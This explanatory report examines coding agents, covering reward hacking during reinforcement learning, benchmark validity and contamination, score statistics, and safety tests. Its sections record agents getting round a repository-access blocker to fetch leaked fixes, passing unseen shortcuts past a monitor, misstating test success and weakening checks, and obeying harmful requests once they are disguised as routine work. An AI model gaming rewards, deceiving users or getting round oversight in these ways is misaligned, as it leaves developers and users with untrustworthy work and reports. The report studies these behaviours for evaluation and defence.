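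A model has to recognise that something is missing before it can ask about it unprompted. *Ambig-SWE* (2025), by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, found that closed and open-weight models struggled to tell clear instructions from underspecified ones. Developers can train models to ask clarifying questions. *Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) describes a version of the open DeepSeek Coder model fine-tuned to do this, for instance when a request to increment a number doesn't state the amount. The study assumes that users always answer correctly, which real users may not do.

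SWE-chat, a 2026 study of real coding sessions cited by King and Flanigan, found that agents asked for clarification only 1 to 2 percent of the time, while users corrected or rejected their output 44 percent of the time. Agents may ask so rarely partly because rewards like the one used to train Qwen3-Coder-Next give no credit for asking.

### What an approval shows

A harness can catch some wrong guesses by asking the user to approve an action first. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that it typically asks about actions outside a default scope, such as opening files outside the project or running a command that isn't on an approved list. The harness can log each approval, but a click doesn't show that the user read the command. To measure how often users approve without checking, researchers would need other evidence, such as the time between request and click, or whether users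 approve a harmless planted command that an attentive user would refuse.

The SWE-chat figure of 44 percent is based on what users did after they saw the output, so it is little help in understanding approvals given beforehand. The same is true of a much larger record in the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which covers 535,737 exchanges between software engineers at the company and a coding assistant. A language model labelled each of the engineers' replies. Excluding opening requests, 20.0 percent were negative, 3.5 percent positive and 76.6 percent neutral. About a fifth of the reasons for negative replies were misunderstood requests. In neutral replies, the engineer often just moved on to the next request. Presumably some of those engineers had checked the work and others had not, but the labels don't distinguish between them.

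Even an attentive user may be unable to judge a single command. One of Gui's test tasks was to repair a build failure, and searching the computer's installed packages was a sensible part of the job. In other tasks, the same kind of search was part of an attempt to find a leaked answer. The user would have needed to follow the whole run to tell them apart.

### Why a passing test rewards any route to a pass

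In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, the reward usually depends on whether the final code passes hidden tests. The agent can earn it by working out the fix, but it can also engage in reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task it was meant to measure. For example, the agent can find a published copy of the fix, alter the tests, or write code that recognises the test input and returns the expected answer.

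A made-up example shows how quickly training can favour it. Suppose a model attempts a hard bug 100 times. In 90 attempts it works on the code, and nine of those pass. In the other ten it searches for the published fix, and nine of those pass too. Many training algorithms compare each reward with the average for the same task:

A = r − r̄

Here r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, r̄ is the average over all attempts, and a positive A makes the choices in that attempt more likely. With 18 passes in 100 attempts, r̄ is 0.18. The average A is 0.10 − 0.18 = −0.08 for attempts at honest work and 0.90 − 0.18 = +0.72 for searches. The algorithm therefore trains the model to search more and work on the code less, even though nobody intended this and the model needs no wish to cheat.

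If honest work fixes an easy bug 95 times in 100, the same calculation would slightly favour it. Leaving such tasks out of training, as Qwen's team did, therefore makes shortcuts more valuable.

### The Qwen3-Coder-Next blocker

Qwen's team knew about one such shortcut before it trained Qwen3-Coder-Next. A project's version history can contain the later commit, or saved change, that fixed the bug. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the team removed the links, branches and tags that could lead an agent to that commit. Later in reinforcement learning, the agents found other routes to the fix. They tried to reconnect the local project to GitHub, or to download its history or another copy of it.

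Cutting off internet access would have stopped this, but the team considered that unreasonable because agents also need the network to install packages and read documentation. The team added a rule that blocked any tool call containing both a link to a code repository and a keyword for network access, and returned a message that the action was prohibited. After inspecting trajectories by hand, the team reported that the rule had effectively eliminated reward hacking. The average run grew to 130 turns during training with this blocker.

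The team interprets the longer runs as a sign that the model had learned to work over long horizons. That is plausible, since a model that can't fetch the fix has more work to do. But the turn count doesn't show what the agent did with the extra turns. It could have used some of them to look for another way around the rule, and the only way to find out is to read the trajectories.

Manual inspection can prove that hacking occurs by finding one clear case, but finding none is weaker evidence that it doesn't occur. If inspectors read n randomly chosen runs and find no hacking, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. A hundred clean runs would therefore be compatible with a rate of about 3 percent, or 3,000 hacked runs in a training process with 100,000. In its account of the inspection, the team does not state how many runs it read, how it chose them, or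 what it counted as hacking.

Readers can also overlook a shortcut that they aren't expecting or that looks like ordinary work. For example, a run in which the model writes down a fix it remembers from pretraining may look like one in which it works the fix out. Reviewers of the same record don't always agree, either. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, an audit by Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), human annotators and a panel of language models agreed on whether a run contained an attempted shortcut in 87.8 percent of cases. The inspection of Qwen3-Coder-Next supports only the conclusion that the known ways of fetching a fix had become rare in training with the blocker on, and people who download the model get the weights without the blocker.

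The Qwen Team later concluded that closing known leaks was insufficient. *The Verification Horizon* examines runs by Qwen-Turbo, an internal model, in environments whose version histories the team had cleaned. The agent still searched the version history in 21 percent of runs, but those runs passed slightly less often than average. It fetched the solution from elsewhere in only 4.3 percent of runs, and 72.3 percent of those passed, compared with 60.0 percent overall. These are correlations, and the agent may search more when a task is hard, but of the two behaviors, training would reinforce fetching the solution from elsewhere.

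### How often other open models do it

Ludwig and colleagues at Nvidia audited three open-weight models on two sets of coding tasks. They ran each task three times and had three language models judge every trajectory by majority vote. The ordinary prompt gave no rules about where the agents could look. A second prompt required them to solve the problem independently and ruled out published fixes, later commits, remembered solutions and local caches. The figures below are percentages of all runs with internet access.

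| Tasks and model | Attempted a shortcut | Passed with the help of one | Attempted after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-bench Multilingual** | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 60.7 | 35.7 | 14.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 84.7 | 63.9 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 90.1 | 72.1 | 13.8 |
| **DeepSWE** | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 89.1 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 55.5 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 74.6 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

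Shortcuts rarely worked on DeepSWE because its tasks were original, which left less for an agent to find. Agents still tried them in more than half of the runs. Disconnecting the network hardly changed how often they tried on either DeepSWE or SWE-bench Multilingual, but it lowered scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, where GLM-5.3-Flash fell from 87.7 to 75.1 percent.

These rates depend heavily on the definition of a shortcut. Ludwig and colleagues count code that a model reconstructs from its memory of the published project as a shortcut. Gui treats such recall as honest because the knowledge was already in the model when the run began. The judges in the Nvidia audit were the same three models whose runs they judged, which makes the comparison with human annotators important, but that comparison covered only the Qwen runs.

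Gui gave agents 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, in a read-only environment with no network and no later commits, so there was no existing answer to find. He tested DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, MiMo and MiniMax models, including several of the newest, and each made three attempts per task. Nearly all of them looked for the answer at some point. In one run, GLM-5.3 Flash recalled that the bug had already been fixed in the video software FFmpeg. It tried to download the fix, checked whether the connection had really failed, searched the project for later versions, and finally worked out a fix from the code.

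The study records which kinds of search appeared for each task, but not how many runs contained them. Of the nine FFmpeg and LLVM tasks other than the build failure, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash searched for an answer on eight, GLM-5.3 on three and Kimi K2.7 on none. More models tended to search on harder tasks, as we would expect from the calculation above. Gui concludes that the models learned the habit in training environments that did leak answers. That fits the pattern, but he had no access to their training.

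Closed models take shortcuts too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Rogero, 2026), reports that the editor company Cursor had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, and that 63 percent of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution. Gui found no such attempts by the same model on his 20 tasks and concluded that recent Claude models no longer had the problem. The Cursor audit makes that doubtful. Its agents could reach published fixes, so a model's behavior in a sealed environment may be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere.

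Some tests favour the open models. In one configuration of the text games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never used a planted exploit. Researchers went on to study hacking by three closed models in that configuration. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports difficulty getting Qwen 3 models to hack through reinforcement learning, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models much more readily carried hacking over from one coding problem to another. Publishing a model's weights is therefore unlikely to cause hacking, and the training and test environment seem to matter more.

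### Honest error, reward hacking and deception

The date bug can illustrate three ways an agent might deliver bad code. In an honest error, the agent makes the program read every date with the day first. The tests pass, but the program now misreads files from American customers, which no test covers. In reward hacking, the agent makes the program return 3 April for the exact text used in the test, without fixing the bug. In deception, the agent never gets the tests to run but tells the user that they all passed.

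An honest error and a hack can produce the same test result, so a reviewer has to examine the code or the trajectory to tell them apart. Deception depends on what the agent leads a person to believe. An agent that copies a published fix and reports doing so has hacked a reward meant for independent work without deceiving anyone.

*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that a prompt stressing valid results made agents' accounts of their work more accurate but reduced hacking only slightly. Across 552 pairs of runs with and without the prompt, the share that hacked fell from 61 to 56 percent. Among pairs in which both runs hacked, the share of agents that recognised the shortcut but presented it as a success fell from 55.5 to 36.6 percent, and the share that explicitly recognised the result as invalid rose from 9.7 to 26.5 percent.

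Deception also occurs outside tests. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce examined the SWE-chat sessions and often found agents misstating their success or weakening a check on their work. Nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case.

Researchers disagree about whether learning to reward hack makes a model more deceptive in general. In experiments that Rogero summarises, Anthropic found that it sharply increased deception and sabotage. The forum post *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports no such increase after training Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b in environments that were easy to hack. Its author notes that those environments were almost certainly less realistic than Anthropic's.

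### Would better tests solve the problem?

Some kinds of reward hacking are just the result of poor tests. A second test with another date would expose the program that always returns 3 April. Screening out unclear tasks and mismatched tests, as the Qwen Team did for Qwen3-Coder-Next, also helps. In *The Verification Horizon*, training on screened tasks gave better results on two of three benchmarks and similar results on the third.

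Better checks helped with web pages too. When a judge model scored the code and screenshots, the model being trained learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. A judge that watched recordings of the page in use did not have this weakness.

No test of the finished code can detect a copied fix. If the agent downloads the change that the project's maintainers wrote, its code is correct and should pass every fair test. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* concludes that rewarding outcomes is no longer enough and that developers have to consider how the agent produced its solution.

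The Qwen Team did this with a monitor that examined each run's commands, network access and edits, and reduced the reward for suspicious steps. The team regularly reviewed new runs and added any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. On average across three benchmarks, the share of runs that passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6 to 0.6 percent, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.2 to 60.5 percent. The combined pass rate fell from 68.8 to 61.1 percent, so a developer who looked only at passing tests would have chosen the model that took more shortcuts.

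The measured rate of 0.6 percent counts only the patterns the monitor recognises, and training had penalised the model for those same patterns. A new kind of shortcut would count as a clean pass until a reviewer noticed it. One partial check is ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. An agent can pass the tests only by hacking, so no judge is needed to interpret each run. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used ImpossibleBench on the open-weight gpt-oss-20b and found that earlier training in good character did not stop the model from learning to hack when the reward favoured it.

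One could also fairly object to calling all of this cheating, since a programmer who finds a published fix for a bug will usually use it, with her employer's approval. The ordinary prompt in the Nvidia audit didn't prohibit this. When the prompt was changed to prohibit it, attempts on SWE-bench Multilingual fell from 61–90 percent to 10–14 percent. For these three models, much of what the judges flagged happened because the ordinary prompt didn't specify where the agents could look.

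General appeals to honesty seem to work less well than a list of forbidden sources. In a 2025 test by the evaluation organisation METR, which Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80 percent after a request not to cheat and 95 percent after a request to use only the methods the task's designer intended. *EvilGenie* (2025), by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, found hacking far more common on ambiguous problems than on clear ones in all three closed agents it compared, though only nine of its problems were ambiguous. A clear instruction can therefore prevent some shortcuts that a better test would miss, but an agent that ignores it can still reach anything its environment does not block, which on a programmer's own computer may include other projects and stored passwords.

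## What coding-agent benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most coding benchmarks score runs with automatic tests, as reinforcement learning does, so a poor test can distort training as well as mislead people who compare models. A benchmark is valid for a claim if its scores depend mainly on the ability the claim is about. For example, a benchmark can be good evidence that one model repairs Python bugs better than another, but poor evidence that either could look after a company's software overnight.

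### From single functions to whole jobs

EvalPlus, a widely used older benchmark, tests whether a model can write short Python functions, one at a time. The model writes each function in a single answer, and the benchmark runs it on many inputs and checks the results. The model doesn't have to find the right file, run a command or recover from an error, so a high score is little evidence that it can do any of these.

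In Qwen's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, the general model Qwen3-Next scores 89.00 on EvalPlus, while Qwen3-Coder-Next, which the team built from it, scores 86.56. Judged by EvalPlus alone, the additional training made the model slightly worse at programming. But on Aider-Polyglot, which tests code editing in several languages, the score rose from 52.9 to 66.2.

Terminal-Bench instead tests agents on whole jobs on the command line. One task, described in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), is to train a small model to classify Yelp reviews. The model file must be under 150 megabytes, and the model must reach an accuracy of 0.62 on reviews the agent never sees. The agent has to look through the data, train a first version, check its size and probably try again. Every Terminal-Bench task has the same parts as the training environments described earlier, including tests and a reference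 solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026).

Two models' scores are comparable only if both models had the same task, environment, harness, budget and grader. In the Yelp example, the task includes both thresholds, and the environment includes the installed software and any internet connection. The grader is the program that measures the file and tests it on the hidden reviews.

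The budget limits the agent's time, turns or tokens, and it can change a score without anyone noticing. Under a time limit, an agent may fail only because its model runs on a slow server. Terminal-Bench 4.0 therefore allows eight hours for every task, a limit that the strongest models rarely reach. Token use still varies widely between models. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, while the stronger Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

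### One score for a model and its harness

Qwen's team ran several models on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of longer programming tasks, using two harnesses, SWE-Agent and MiniSWE-Agent. SWE-Agent gives the model special commands for viewing and editing files, while MiniSWE-Agent offers little more than the command line. Both had a limit of 300 turns.

| Model | SWE-Agent (%) | MiniSWE-Agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
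| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 51.6 | 50.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.3 | 42.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.0 | 32.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 45.1 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 42.7 | 38.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 40.8 | 39.1 |

With the same weights, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranks second among the five open models in SWE-Agent and last in MiniSWE-Agent, a simpler harness. It outscores Qwen3-Coder-Next in SWE-Agent but trails it in MiniSWE-Agent, so someone who saw results from only one harness would choose a different model depending on which one it was. Claude Opus 4.5 scored just 1.4 points lower in MiniSWE-Agent, so good results carry over between harnesses much better for some models than for others.

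The differences were even larger on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Kimi K2.5 solved 49.4 percent of the tasks when run in one version of Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference harness, but only 9.0 percent in Claude Code. MiniMax-M2.1 did better in Claude Code than in Terminus 2, solving 42.7 percent against 32.6. Qwen's team ran all of these tests, and a figure as low as 9.0 may partly reflect a faulty connection between model and harness. But a user who connected the two in the same way would have the same trouble.

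For this reason, Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results for combinations of model and harness. An evaluator can run every model in the same harness, which makes the comparison even but may handicap some models. Running each model in the harness that suits it best shows what it can do, but the results then depend on both the model and the harness. A company that plans to use its own harness needs to test models in that harness.

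### How the main benchmarks grade a run

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bug reports from 12 Python projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the agent receives the report and the project as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should pass once the agent has fixed the bug. Others, called regression tests, pass on the old code and must still pass afterwards. For a bug involving dates, a regression test might check that the program still sorts dates correctly. A run counts as a success only if every test passes.

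SWE-Bench Pro uses the same scheme for larger changes, such as new features. Verdent's *What is SWE-bench Pro*, a guide from a company that sells a coding tool, reports 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. The benchmark's makers keep the rest private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

Terminal-Bench usually grades what the agent produces, such as a database, a trained model or a mathematical proof. Since version 3.0, the harness has copied these files into a separate container before any test runs, so the agent can't tamper with the tests. The Terminal-Bench team can also regrade old runs after correcting a test. Agents have internet access but are told not to look for solutions to the specific task, an instruction the team found surprisingly effective.

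### What OpenAI's audits found

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers screen 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI had noticed that progress was slowing, and had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. It concluded that at least 59.4 percent of these problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

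The most common flaw, found in 35.5 percent of the audited problems, was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it expects. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8 percent, the tests check for something that the description leaves out. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two other bugs that the programmer fixed at the same time.

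The figure of 59.4 percent covers only the problems OpenAI chose, which a model had repeatedly failed. Flawed tests are one cause of repeated failure, so the figure can't be extended to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the 500. If nobody could pass those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 percent. *From Repositories to Training Environments* lists 96.0 percent for Claude Opus 5, so the model failed about 20 problems and passed at least 62 of the flawed ones. Strong models may be good at guessing which name a project's maintainers would choose, or they may have seen the answers.

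OpenAI found evidence of contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data, for some of the benchmark's problems. Contamination is hard to avoid here because the problems come from popular public projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three closed models about every problem for up to 15 turns, while a judge model checked that GPT-5 did not reveal too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly from a fragment of the problem description, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the description and the fix from only a problem's identification number.

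OpenAI did not question any open-weight models, but they are probably contaminated too. Qwen's team removed pull requests that overlapped with its benchmarks, but its training data included public code up to September 2025. Any recent copy of a project contains the repaired code, even if the pull request that repaired it has been removed. With open weights, anyone can check for contamination more directly by comparing the probability that the model assigns to the original fix with the probability it assigns to an equally good fix written differently.

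OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Frontier models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken. Engineers also reviewed the 286 tasks, five to a task, and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

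An independent audit, in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI also counted tasks that are too easy to pass. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests, which accept incomplete solutions, as the main problem. Tasks with weak tests raise scores instead of capping them, so Hyrax (2026), on a software vendor's blog, isn't quite right to describe a "noise ceiling" of about 70 percent.

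Leaked solutions also raised scores on SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. When Cursor blocked those histories and restricted internet access, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, according to Hyrax.

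A benchmark with flawed tasks can still be useful for ranking models. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, about the same share as in SWE-Bench Pro. After version 2.1 corrected them, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order hardly changed. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, though neighbouring agents may still have swapped places. For unattended use, the success rate matters more than the ranking, and version 2.0 understated it by up to 12 points.

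### What has replaced them, and how open models score

No single benchmark has become the standard. Vals AI, a company that runs its own evaluations, now uses Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the coding part of its index. DeepSWE consists of original tasks, and NL2Repo-Bench requires agents to build complete projects. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* also lists SlopCode Bench, in which the requirements change as the agent works. OpenAI favours private tasks that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation. Keeping tasks private limits contamination but prevents outsiders from auditing them, as they could with the public parts of SWE-bench.

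The Terminal-Bench team treats its benchmark as software that needs regular repairs. For version 4.0, it removed eight of the 74 tasks in version 3.0 and fixed 19 others. Two of the eight had become too easy, with every model in the latest generation solving them in all five attempts. The version number shows whether old results are still usable, need regrading or need new runs.

Harder tasks can widen the gap between open and closed models. On version 3.0, GLM-5.2 solved 5.1 percent of the tasks when run in Claude Code, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.4 percent in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. On the easier version 2.1, Vals AI measured 67.8 percent for GLM-5.2 and 85.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The harnesses may explain some of the wider gap on version 3.0, since GLM-5.2 ran in another company's product.

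Vals AI's results for version 2.1 cover many open models in a single harness, Terminus 2. As of 1 October 2026, Kimi K3 led the open models with 80.9 percent, compared with 87.6 percent for the closed Claude Opus 5.5. GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had delayed releasing, scored 71.5 percent. The table compares other results from Vals AI with those in *From Repositories to Training Environments*, which gives no source for its figures on models trained by others.

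| Model | Weights | *From Repositories to Training Environments* (%) | Vals AI (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | Hosted version of an open model | 86.6 | 67.4 | 19.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 81.0 (developer's figure) | 67.8 | 13.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 67.2 | 53.6 | 13.6 |
| MiniMax-M3 | Open | 66.0 | 53.6 | 12.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 89.1 | 84.6 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 88.8 | 85.8 | 3.0 |
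| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 73.8 | 76.4 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 70.3 | 70.8 | −0.5 |

All four open models did much worse in Vals AI's runs, while the closed models scored about the same. Claude Opus 5's lead over Qwen3.8-Max grew from less than 3 points to 17. The open models may have scored lower partly because developers choose settings that suit their own models. Most of the open models' higher scores probably came from their developers, whereas the score for Gemini 3.1 Pro matches one on Terminal-Bench's official leaderboard.

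A different harness can't fully explain the gap. AlphaNeural, a site that appears to reproduce Z.ai's model card, lists GLM-5.2's 81.0 percent as a result from Terminus 2, the harness that Vals AI used. Vals AI also applied a time limit, which would hurt models on slow servers. Vals AI's own figures are also open to doubt. Google's new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 57.7 percent and the lighter Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 81.3 percent, a difference that ability is unlikely to explain.

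### How much of a difference is luck

Even with perfect tests, a score depends partly on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. If the tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks solved and n the number of tasks. At 70 percent on 500 tasks, it is √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205, or about 2 points. The usual 95 percent range extends about two standard errors either way, from 66 to 74 percent.

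On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 70.6 percent in SWE-Agent and 71.3 percent in OpenHands. The difference is three or four problems out of 500, which is far too small to show that OpenHands suits the model better, even though both runs used the same problems and so faced the same difficulty. Only the problems on which the runs disagree affect the comparison. If there were 60 of these, and the model solved 32 in OpenHands and the other 28 in SWE-Agent, OpenHands would lead by four problems, with a standard error of about √60, or nearly eight.

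By contrast, chance is very unlikely to explain the 13.6-point gap in DeepSeek-V3.2's results on SWE-Bench Pro. If Qwen's team used the 731 public tasks, the gap is more than five times its standard error.

Agent benchmarks are often much smaller, because each task takes a lot of work to build. For a score of 70 percent, the standard error is almost 5 points with the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and nearly 6 with the 66 tasks of version 4.0. Evaluators can reduce the effect of chance in individual runs by repeating them. Vals AI's scores are all multiples of 1/267, so it apparently made three attempts at each of the 89 tasks. If so, the scores of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Max differ by one successful attempt. Repeated runs don't reduce the error that comes from which tasks were selected, because they add no new tasks. A small standard error also doesn't correct for flawed tests or contamination,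 which can bias every run in the same direction.

### Succeeding three times in a row

An average score also doesn't show how reliably an agent can repeat the same task. Suppose an agent updates a project's dependencies every night, and each attempt has a 70 percent chance of success, independently of earlier attempts. The chance of three successes in a row is about 34 percent (0.7³), and the chance of ten in a row is less than 3 percent. After a failure, an unattended pipeline may keep using broken code until someone notices.

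Some developers publish a figure called pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent succeeds on 70 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, its pass@3 would be 97 percent. That figure is useful to someone who can run the agent several times and recognise a good result. For a nightly job that has to work every time, the relevant figure is the 34 percent chance that all three attempts succeed.

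These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that every task is equally hard for the agent. In practice, an agent may nearly always complete some tasks and nearly always fail others. The table shows three made-up agents with the same average score.

| Success rate on individual tasks | Average score (%) | Tasks solved three times out of three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 70 | 34 |
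| 95% on half the tasks, 45% on the other half | 70 | 47 |
| 100% on seven tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 70 | 70 |

The company would be best off with the agent in the bottom row, because it could find out which jobs the agent can't do and give them to someone else. It couldn't identify that agent from the average score and would need the results of repeated attempts at each task, like those OpenAI collected when it ran o3 64 times on every problem in SWE-bench Verified.

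Repeated attempts can also affect each other. Benchmarks start each attempt from a fresh copy of the project, but in the company's pipeline, a bad change made on Monday becomes part of the code the agent works with on Tuesday. Several attempts may also fail for the same reason, such as a harness update or an outage at the site that supplies software packages.

The same problem makes retries less useful than they seem. The agent in the bottom row fails on 30 percent of the tasks. If its attempts were independent, three would all fail only 2.7 percent of the time, but in fact all three fail on the same 30 percent of tasks as one attempt. Running three copies of the model and comparing their answers also has this weakness, because the copies are likely to make the same mistakes.

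### What a sound report of a score states

To rely on a published score, a reader needs to know the harness, its version and the budget. *From Repositories to Training Environments* gives these details for its trained models, including the Claude Code version (2.1.140) and the limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* also lists each run's effort setting, which controls how much reasoning a model does. Evaluators can check their own set-up by first reproducing a known result. The Center for AI Safety did this with OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4, as described in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, and also documented its hardware.

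A report should state the agent's average score with its margin of error, how many attempts it made at each task, and how many tasks it solved every time. It should also state whether the agent could reach the internet or the project's later history, what rules it was given about using them, and whether anyone read the successful runs. After several cases of cheating, Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* required submissions to include the trajectory of every passing run, and a run that finds its solution online now scores zero.

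Readers can start checking for contamination by comparing the dates of the tasks with those of the training data, and by looking at the results of any attempt to make the model recite solutions. Some benchmarks include a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the benchmark's files and keep them out of training data. This works only if developers search for the string and every copy of the tasks includes it.

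Reports on open models also need to identify the exact weights and their quantization. For example, a score for Qwen3.8-Max applies to the hosted version, not the download. Rounding errors from quantization that hardly matter in a single answer can add up over a hundred turns. If a company retrains the model on its own code, it has to test the new weights itself, because the published score applies only to the original ones.

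## Testing whether a coding agent acts safely

Coding benchmarks check whether an agent finished its task, but rarely what else it did to the machine or whose instructions it followed. Safety tests check these things too. Whether an agent is safe involves five separate questions, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

The company whose agent works on bug reports every night could be harmed in several ways. An employee could ask the agent to build a secret way into the program. A stranger could file a bug report containing instructions to send out the company's passwords. The agent could delete a directory that nobody mentioned, or fix the dates with code that lets outsiders read the customer database. The downloaded weights could also make it write unsafe code only when a certain phrase appears in the project.

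| Question | Suitable test | What the grader inspects |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent carry out harmful requests from its user? | Harmful tasks, asked directly and as part of ordinary work | Commands, and the changed state of the system |
| Does it obey instructions planted in material it reads? | Harmless tasks with an attacker's text in a file, issue or web page | Whether the attacker's action happened, and whether the final message mentions it |
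| Does it take damaging actions nobody asked for? | Harmless tasks with something valuable within reach | Files and settings before and after the run |
| Is the code it writes secure? | Ordinary programming tasks with hidden security tests | The finished code under attack |
| Do the weights hide behaviour that a trigger sets off? | The same tasks with and without possible triggers | Differences between paired runs |

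A single safety score could mislead by averaging very different results, as GLM-5.2 illustrates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested the model in mid-2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), no publicly available hijacking attack worked on it, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing an exploit.

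### Harmful requests from the user

Three benchmarks from 2024, AgentHarm, RedCode and AgentDojo, helped move safety testing from chat answers to agents that use tools. The harmful goals in *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (Ge, Sun and colleagues, 2026) come from RedCode and cover 25 kinds of risky situation, with 30 unsafe operations each.

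One such operation might add a command to a startup file so that the command runs again in every later session. For each operation, the researchers defined what evidence would show that it had happened, such as a changed file or a particular tool call. They ran each test in a fresh container, recorded the agent's commands and compared the files before and after. They then classified each run as a refusal, a failure or a success for the attacker. A run counted as a failure if the agent promised to make the change but never did, and as a success if the agent made the change, even after voicing doubts.

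The researchers first asked for the operation directly. Then another model, GPT-4.1, rewrote the request as a routine engineering job, such as a regression test, with the unsafe operation as one step. If the agent refused or failed, GPT-4.1 revised the request based on what had gone wrong, for up to two rounds. The table shows some of the results for operations supplied as ready-made code.

| Model and harness | Refused when asked directly (%) | Carried out when asked directly (%) | Refused after disguise (%) | Carried out after disguise (%) |
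|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 in ReAct (open) | 15.9 | 73.9 | 1.3 | 92.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B in ReAct (open) | 58.5 | 34.4 | 1.9 | 53.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B in OpenCodeInterpreter (open) | 32.1 | 5.7 | 10.4 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5.1 in Codex CLI (closed) | 17.2 | 79.7 | 2.3 | 96.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code (closed) | 28.3 | 69.8 | 7.6 | 92.5 |

Across the twelve combinations of model and research harness, which exclude the two commercial products, agents carried out an average of 44.4 percent of the operations written as code when asked directly and 73.6 percent when the requests were disguised. For operations described in words, the averages were 28.0 and 52.9 percent. Ge and colleagues present 44.36 and 28.02 percent as refusal rates, but their results table shows that these are the shares carried out. Agents refused an average of 33.8 percent of direct requests written as code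 and 52.3 percent of those described in words. The paper's headline comparison is therefore between two rates of unsafe action, although disguise still had a large effect.

The rates for direct requests are high partly because RedCode's goals include tasks such as listing files and calculating tax, which a sensible agent has little reason to refuse. The open models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the study is better evidence for its grading method than for how today's open models behave. The commercial agents, which used closed models and their developers' own harnesses, were no harder to mislead than DeepSeek-V3.

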